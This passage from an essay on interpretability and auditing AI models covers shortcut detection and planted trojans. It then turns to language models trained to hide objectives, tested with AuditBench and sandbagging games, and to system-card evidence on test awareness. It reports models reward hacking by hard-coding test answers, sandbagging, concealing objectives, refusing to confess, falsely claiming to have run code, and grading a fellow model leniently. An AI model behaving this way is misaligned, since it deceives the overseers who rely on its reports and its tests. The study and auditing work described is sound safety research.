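A slider like DimSteer's may be the most practical way for MI to serve end users, because a writer can judge the resulting text without understanding what the slider does inside the model. Used this way, however, the slider is a control rather than an explanation. Barez and colleagues think that methods that put activations into words are particularly accessible to users. This is plausible, but SHAP's charts also looked accessible to the data scientists who misread them.

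### Better explanations or better evidence of performance

Researchers have drawn two lessons from these results. One is to design explanations around what people have to do. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to specify which actions an explanation should make possible and test whether people carry them out better. For a loan officer, this could mean replacing a chart of importance scores with a warning that the applicant's income is far outside the usual range and a suggestion to check the payslip. The apartment experiments support this approach, since a note about the unusual layout helped where the full formula had not. The experiments also suggest asking officers for their own judgement before showing them the network's.

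Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that developers should stop trying to win users' trust with explanations. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence in a system, from reliance, which is depending on it because it has performed consistently. People rely on many things they don't understand. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify its performance. They would leave the study of models' internals to technical specialists and not present the results to the public as reasons for a decision.

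They argue, in part, that if an explanation matched a model completely, the model would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. They conclude that any explanation of a black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But an incomplete explanation can still be shown to be true. "You would have got the loan with an income of 40,000 dollars" leaves out almost everything about the network, yet anyone who can rerun it can confirm the statement.

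The experiments give their proposal better support. Bansal and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence, a simple form of evidence about its performance, worked as well as explaining its answers. The pooled results suggest that asking people to approve each answer makes decisions worse when the AI is clearly better than they are. Dividing the work may be better, because experiments in the 2026 analysis that gave people and AI separate parts of a task had better results, although this finding is exploratory too.

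Verified performance is most useful to the officer, who needs to know when the network tends to fail, and less useful to the applicant. A network that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about a particular applicant, and European law entitles them to an account of how it reached the decision. The lender's evidence is also weakest for the people it refuses, because it eventually learns whether approved applicants repaid their loans but never learns whether the others would have.

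## Using explanations to find faults in a model

Both kinds of explanation are meant to help developers and auditors find faults in a model. Suppose the lender trains a network on repaid loans from its own files and defaulted loans from a bank it has bought. The bank's clerks entered 99 for years at the current address whenever they had not asked the applicant. The network could learn to predict default from the 99s, look accurate on further records from the same two sources, and then do badly on new applicants.

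Importance scores for one of the bank's records might rank years at the current address first. An auditor who notices that the value is 99 can change it to 5 and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. But new applications contain no 99s, so an auditor who explains only the model's decisions on those would see nothing odd.

### Markings on chest X-rays

Researchers made much the same mistake in 2020, when several groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They took the images of infected patients from one source and the rest from another, so a network could tell the two groups apart by any difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what they learned. Their images of patients without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, and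 the 408 COVID-19 images came from a collection gathered from scientific publications and websites. The networks did well on unseen images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

Saliency maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the two sources. They also highlighted arrows that appeared only in the COVID-19 collection. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 changed as the maps implied, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image also raised the odds, so the networks were using the patient's position too.

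The maps were useful because DeGrave and colleagues already suspected a fault, knew that the two sources differed, and checked the highlighted areas by intervention. Testing on outside data had shown that the networks had a fault, but not what it was. It could also have missed part of the problem, because some differences in position were also present in the Spanish images and may have raised the networks' scores on them.

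A developer can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can distinguish the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. This test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in the public COVIDx dataset, but none in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. Developers can run it before training a diagnostic model, but it detects only shortcuts that somebody has thought of and does not show whether a particular model uses them.

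### Planted faults

Because nobody knew beforehand what the COVID-19 networks had learned, researchers cannot tell how many of their faults the maps missed. They can measure how often explanations miss a fault by planting one themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In one task, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images produced the answer linked to it in training more than 85% of the time.

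When an image contained the tag, a faulty classifier's saliency maps highlighted it. The maps of sound classifiers often highlighted it too, even though those classifiers ignored the tag. No method reliably revealed the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

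| What participants saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept vectors | 4 | 3 | 2 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty classifier without a warning, and only people who saw concept vectors did so after one. The saliency maps had some effect, since the median fell from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who answered "perhaps" might still release the model. Concept vectors worked best after a warning probably because someone has to choose which concepts to test, and a tag is easy to test once someone has chosen it.

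*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the wider conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts that the user does not know about. Adebayo and colleagues' own figures are partly consistent with this. On images without the tag, three of the four saliency methods gave only weakly similar maps for the sound and faulty classifiers, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, so the planted fault had changed even these maps. But users normally have no sound copy of the model for comparison and cannot see the change.

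Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. Trojans are faults that make a particular trigger produce an unrelated output. A smiley-face patch made the classifier label almost any picture a bullfrog, and a real fork in the picture sometimes made it answer "cicada". They tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch, measuring how well each method's map matched the patch's location. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector. The test involved no users, so the poor results came from the maps and not from people misreading them.

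Attribution methods also need an image with the trigger in it, which a developer who doesn't know about a trojan is unlikely to have. So Casper and colleagues turned to feature synthesis, which generates images that push the classifier towards a chosen output. They judged it by how much the methods helped people find the triggers. The synthesis methods achieved more than the attribution methods without needing an example of the trigger, but Casper and colleagues saw much room for improvement. The test was easier than a real search in one way, because each method started from the output that the trojan produced, whereas an auditor would have to search all 1,000 of the classifier's labels.

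### Looking for hidden behaviour in language models

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have run similar tests with language models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had teams of researchers try to discover it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Barez and colleagues add that the teams used different techniques so that researchers could compare them.

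Four teams are too few for a firm comparison, though, and the results depend on the teams' skill as well as their tools. One technique the exercise introduced makes the model write the *user's* next message, and does not use the model's activations. It may work because a model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder exercise, in which one team tried to identify which of ten models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. The exercise could not measure how often any method works, because a team can play only once before it learns the answer. The paper also warns that a method that succeeds after the answer is known might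 not have succeeded before. The same warning applies to any interpretability result in which researchers find a mechanism for a behaviour they had already seen.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoid the problem by using an AI agent as the auditor, since it starts each audit afresh. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, covering 14 hidden behaviours. For instance, some versions flatter the user in every answer, and others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They also trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

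The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under audit, and it usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools over all 56 versions, with 16 audits of each.

| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
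| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Has the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | Has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | Provides summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the activations in a direction meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

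The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the three best tools were no better than ordinary chat. None of the three reads or changes the model's activations.

Tools that used the activations included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On the easiest versions, which were trained on documents and with the milder method, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions trained with the stricter method, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 of the versions, all trained with the milder method, which may account for part of the difference.

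The same caution applies to the paper's best example of a sparse autoencoder helping. Some versions were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In 16 audits of one such version, the agent discovered this once with chat alone and 8 times with the autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of governments. But this version was among the 12 used for tuning, and the agent succeeded in 15 audits when it used prefilling with a helper.

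Sometimes a tool found the right clue but the agent did not follow it up. In one case, the model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering did harm, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. Data scientists who misread SHAP charts had a similar difficulty, so accurate evidence from a tool may still not help the person or agent using it.

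No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest versions, which were trained on conversations with the stricter method. A stronger agent might use all the tools better. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces in a model, so faults that arise gradually in normal training could be harder to find.

### Simple alternatives

Tools that read activations also need to be compared with simpler ways of doing the same job. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a comparison for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. Classifiers built on the features of sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes on the same activations, and the team gave its work on autoencoders a lower priority. The result is evidence against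 breaking activations into features when the developer already knows what to detect, but not against looking inside models, since probes do that too.

Prompting is the best simple alternative to steering a model through its activations. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, instructions in the prompt changed the behaviour of two Gemma models more successfully than any method that altered their activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. Barez and colleagues also describe prompting as often better than more invasive methods, but note that its effect can weaken over long conversations and that it leaves the model itself unchanged, which matters if someone gets round the prompt.

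Knowing the mechanism behind a fault may help less in repairing it than one would expect. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, finds the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact, and the editing method ROME then changes the weights there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that the tracing results gave almost no indication of which layer would be best to edit, and that editing other layers could work just as well. A later layer can override what an earlier one supplies, so the best layer to edit need not be the one that supplies the fact. ROME can still edit facts well, but its success is weak evidence that the tracing found where the model stores them.

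Other work on removing knowledge has had better results by editing the model's internals. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, which uses a sparse autoencoder to find features for an unwanted concept, such as biological toxins, and then changes the weights that produce those features. It reduced the model's accuracy on the concept to near chance, did little damage to its general abilities, and was more precise than competing methods. Prompting can't do this because it leaves the knowledge in the weights.

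### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Results like these have divided MI researchers over what to work on. Barez and colleagues call one side *pragmatic* interpretability and trace it to Nanda and colleagues (2025). Its supporters choose a task that can be measured on today's models and that resembles a future safety problem, such as finding a planted objective. They then use whatever method works, even if it does not involve the model's internals. They count a probe that catches a dangerous behaviour as a success even if nobody can explain how the behaviour arises.

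*Ambitious* interpretability, which Barez and colleagues associate with Gao (2025), still aims to explain completely how a model works. Its supporters argue that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden fault. Because current methods fail strict tests, Gao proposes starting with looser ones and tightening them as the methods improve. One measure is whether people can predict when an internal feature will be active from its description. Another is whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, without loss of performance.

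Barez and colleagues rate the ambitious approach as slow and hard to apply to large models, but highly robust against a model that tries to deceive its examiners. They rate the pragmatic approach as quick and easy to scale, but only moderately robust. The high rating assumes that the ambitious approach succeeds, which it has not done for any large model. Today's circuits and features lack this robustness because several explanations can pass the same tests.

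The AuditBench results partly support each side. They support pragmatists because simple tools beat those that read activations, and it took a measurable task to show this. But as the models became better at hiding their faults, nearly all of the tools stopped helping, including the simple ones. If future models hide their faults better than these do, tools that worked on today's models may not be enough. That is a reason to look for something better, though it does not show that a complete account is possible.

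The two approaches also provide different information about a fault. Testers might discover that a model gives up a safeguard when a user threatens to delete the model. Developers can then block similar threats, but Barez and colleagues argue that the discovery does not show why the safeguard failed, and that developers need some idea of the cause to predict which other prompts would defeat it. Some researchers are trying to make causes easier to find by training networks whose parts are simpler to understand. It is still unknown whether this can lead to complete understanding of a powerful model.

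### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is a document in which a developer reports how it tested a new model. Anthropic's cards regularly include interpretability work, mainly because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so the tests could miss its faults.

Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit crimes such as blackmail, according to the model's card, which Willison (2025) quotes. The model had often written that it was probably being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent real situations. Barez and colleagues report that researchers studying Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a direction in the activations linked to recognising tests and suppressed it, which let them observe the model's behaviour without that awareness. Barez and colleagues use this as an example of the pragmatic approach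 because the researchers did not need to explain how the model recognised a test.

Internal evidence later corrected a misleading result about Claude Opus 4.6. The model's card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported that it mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor did, which alone would have made the tests look more reliable. But internal and external analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. In a June 2026 card, Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely separated tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

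By September 2026, the method had become more elaborate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activation at a token into a description in words. A version of Claude acting as an investigator read conversations that other monitoring had flagged and looked for places where these descriptions differed from what the model wrote. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

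In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that the second of its two versions "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The descriptions of its activations included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In another case, a simulated user had become heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well and neither side mentioned graders, but the descriptions presented the conversation as a graded exercise. Much later, the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play or a test.

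A reader could have discovered the false claim about the game from the conversation alone. The descriptions also indicate that the model represented the claim as false, which matters because a developer might treat a lie differently from a mistake. The investigator only read the activations and did not change them, so the evidence is an association, as it is for a probe, and is weaker than the evidence from the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. Using Claude to examine Claude also creates a risk of leniency. In a separate test, Anthropic found that the model graded bad conduct about 0.1 points out of 10 more kindly when told that the author was Claude.

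Anthropic used the readings to judge how far to trust its other tests. It concluded that none of the patterns pointed to significant misalignment and that they resembled those in earlier models. The same card raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but because of incidents in cybersecurity tests rather than anything in the activations. The clearest decision linked to test awareness is still the withholding of the Haiku 4.5 results, which relied on the model's words.

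The problem persists. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Outsiders can check only part of this. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the 5.2 models' underlying system before release, and Anthropic engages outside testers for its other models too. But Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the September card. The activations behind the card's examples came from an early version of the model, so even a customer with full access to the released version could not reproduce them. Readers must rely on Anthropic's choice of examples and its account of how often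 the patterns occurred.

### Cost and access

An auditor can do a lot without a model's weights. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only queries, as does checking how the output changes when a 99 in a loan application is replaced with a 5. The saliency maps in the COVID-19 study required weights, so DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks on the same kind of data, which took about five hours each on an ordinary graphics card. Their results are evidence about models built that way, not about any particular hospital's system.

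Rebuilding a large language model is not feasible. The tools that did best in AuditBench do not use the model's activations, but even they are not available to everyone. An auditor must control the raw text that the model receives to supply the first words of an answer or to have the model write as the user, and a company's public service may not allow this. "Black-box" access, which usually means access to inputs and outputs only, can therefore range from a chat window to full control of the prompt.

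Work on a model's internals takes more resources. Researchers have to train an autoencoder or a similar tool for the model in question, and the raw results are too long and noisy to use directly. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their autoencoder and activation oracles in several stages before their agent could work with it. Human auditing exercises also take up experts' time, and experts cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer.

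For these reasons, it makes sense to start with the training data and ordinary tests. In the lender's case, these would probably reveal the 99s in an afternoon. If they reveal nothing, importance scores can suggest which inputs to change next. Examining the model's internals is most justified when the model might behave differently under test, because more testing of the same kind may then miss the fault. But this work usually depends on the developer, who holds the weights and decides which outsiders may see them.
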